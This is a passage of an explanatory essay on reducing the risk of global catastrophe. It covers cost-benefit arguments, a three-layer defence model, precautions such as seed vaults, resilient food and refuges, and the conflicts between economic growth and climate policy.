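The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as modest but don't derive from studies of each measure. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points. If the true risk were a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove a third of that risk to be worth the money.

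The same method supports preventing depressions. A worldwide depression that destroyed five years' output would cost over $500 trillion. The invented 20% chance per century from the earlier example is about 2.2% per decade, so the expected loss per decade is about $11 trillion. Cutting that chance by a tenth would be worth $1.1 trillion before discounting, not counting deaths or effects on the distant future.

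Climate policy is harder for a single government to justify, because each country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts while the benefits are spread across the world. Shulman and Thornley point out that switching to renewable energy can fail a cost-benefit test for one country but pass it for a group of countries that share the cost.

They also argue against asking governments to go much further. Counting the loss of all future generations in full could justify cutting pensions and medical care to reduce risk by tiny amounts, and voters would soon remove a government that made such cuts. They make an exception for what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive now, such as a refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year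 on them.

### Three layers of defence

The value of one precaution depends on which others are already in place. In Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a danger has to get through three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. The chance of extinction from that danger is

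chance that it starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that it then ends humanity.

Halving any of these probabilities halves the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening the layer whose probability people can halve most cheaply, not the one where it would fall by the most percentage points. A large asteroid impact, for example, would almost certainly cause global damage, so spending on the middle layer would achieve little. Finding and deflecting asteroids, or securing food supplies, would be better.

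When all three layers can help, a large budget should cover all of them. Suppose that in each layer the first halving costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. Spending $7 billion on one layer buys three halvings, which cuts the risk to 1/8. Spreading the money buys one halving in every layer and a second in two of them, which cuts the risk to 1/32. A budget of $1 billion buys only one halving, so it has to go to a single layer.

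The layers apply to both catastrophes, although the authors considered only extinction:

| Layer | Economic catastrophe | Climate catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Bank capital rules, deposit insurance | Cutting emissions |
| Response | Emergency lending, relief for the unemployed | Adaptation, food aid |
| Resilience | Keeping courts, schools and power stations open | Food that survives extreme conditions, refuges |

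About $30 of climate spending goes to mitigation for every dollar that goes to adaptation, and almost nothing goes to survival after a collapse. Diminishing returns suggest moving some of the next money to adaptation and survival. But warming lasts for thousands of years, so cutting emissions also helps anyone who has to rebuild after a collapse. People who care about deaths in catastrophes short of extinction have a further reason to favour prevention, since refuges protect only the people inside them.

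Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say how to divide money between different dangers.

### Measures that help after either catastrophe

Some precautions would be useful whatever caused a collapse, so their value doesn't depend on settling which cause is more likely.

Food matters most. Moving cold-tolerant crops to where they would still grow could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter, according to research by ALLFED. ALLFED has also studied seaweed farms and factories that make food from carbon dioxide. But much of this work deals with sudden cold and darkness. Cold-tolerant crops wouldn't help on a hotter planet, and survivors without industry wouldn't have the large amounts of energy the factories need. In a depression, people usually go hungry because they can't afford the food that farmers are still growing, so cash or rations would help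 more.

Seed stores are cheap and have already proved useful. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway holds more than a million samples. When war drove researchers out of their seed bank near Aleppo, Syria, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. But survivors of a global collapse might be unable to reach the Arctic, so copies near farming regions would be more useful to them.

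A manual for rebuilding technology, like the one Dartnell wants, would also cost little. Its benefit may be modest, since Rodriguez expected books to speed up recovery much less than surviving institutions, which can't be stored in a vault.

Refuges could protect people from a pandemic or a few years without harvests, but they don't prevent economic depressions, and their occupants would eventually have to come out onto a hotter planet. Beckstead doubts that building more refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some protection.

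Leaving accessible coal in the ground would preserve fuel for rebuilding and limit warming. Climate policy already aims to do this, so the extra step would be to protect the shallow deposits that people could mine with simple tools. Protecting them would cost little where cleaner power is already cheaper, but much more where people still depend on a local mine for jobs and electricity.

### Where growth and climate policy conflict

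Climate policy can slow growth. In 2022, the IPCC estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output 1.3–2.7% lower in 2050 than without new policies, before counting the damage avoided. If output grows by 3% a year, even the higher figure is less than one year's growth. For someone who expects a billion-year future, a one-year delay is as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, so even a very small reduction in existential risk would make up for the delay.

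The cost could hurt poor people alive now much more than it hurts the average person. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. If lenders refuse to fund a gas power station and nobody builds anything in its place, the people it would have served stay poor to prevent a tiny amount of warming. A tax on cooking gas can push families back to burning wood, which fills their homes with smoke.

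Such conflicts are smaller where clean energy is cheap. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new large renewable projects now cost less than new fossil-fuel ones, according to Abraham and colleagues. But most of the money for a solar farm is needed upfront, which is a serious obstacle in countries with high interest rates. The least developed countries received only $36 billion of climate finance in 2024, less than 2% of the total.

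Some climate policies would make people better off even if they had no effect on warming. Global Issues reports that the World Health Organization estimates that pricing fossil fuels to reflect the harm they do to health would save 1.2 million lives a year through cleaner air. It would also raise $5.4 trillion a year in tax and bring $3 trillion in other economic benefits. Whether poor families gained would depend on how much of the tax governments returned to them.

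Economic growth can also conflict with climate goals by raising emissions, but ending extreme poverty would add little. Philip Wollburg and colleagues estimated in 2023 that lifting everyone above $2.15 a day by 2050 would add yearly emissions equal to about 5% of the 2019 total. Twenty years of these added emissions would equal about one year of current emissions, or roughly 0.02°C of warming.

Growth beyond that level can add far more. China's carbon dioxide emissions have more than quadrupled since 1990, largely because it burned coal to industrialise. As it industrialised, about 800 million of its people escaped extreme poverty, and few would say they should have stayed poor. But if other large countries followed the same path, the extra warming would be substantial, so helping them grow with cleaner power is worth much more than discouraging growth.

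Competition for aid may be a more immediate problem. Aid from rich countries fell by 23% in 2025, to $174 billion, the steepest yearly fall on record. When governments fund climate projects from a shrinking aid budget, they may have less for vaccines and schools. If that money pays for a solar farm that private investors would have built anyway, people lose the vaccines and emissions don't fall.
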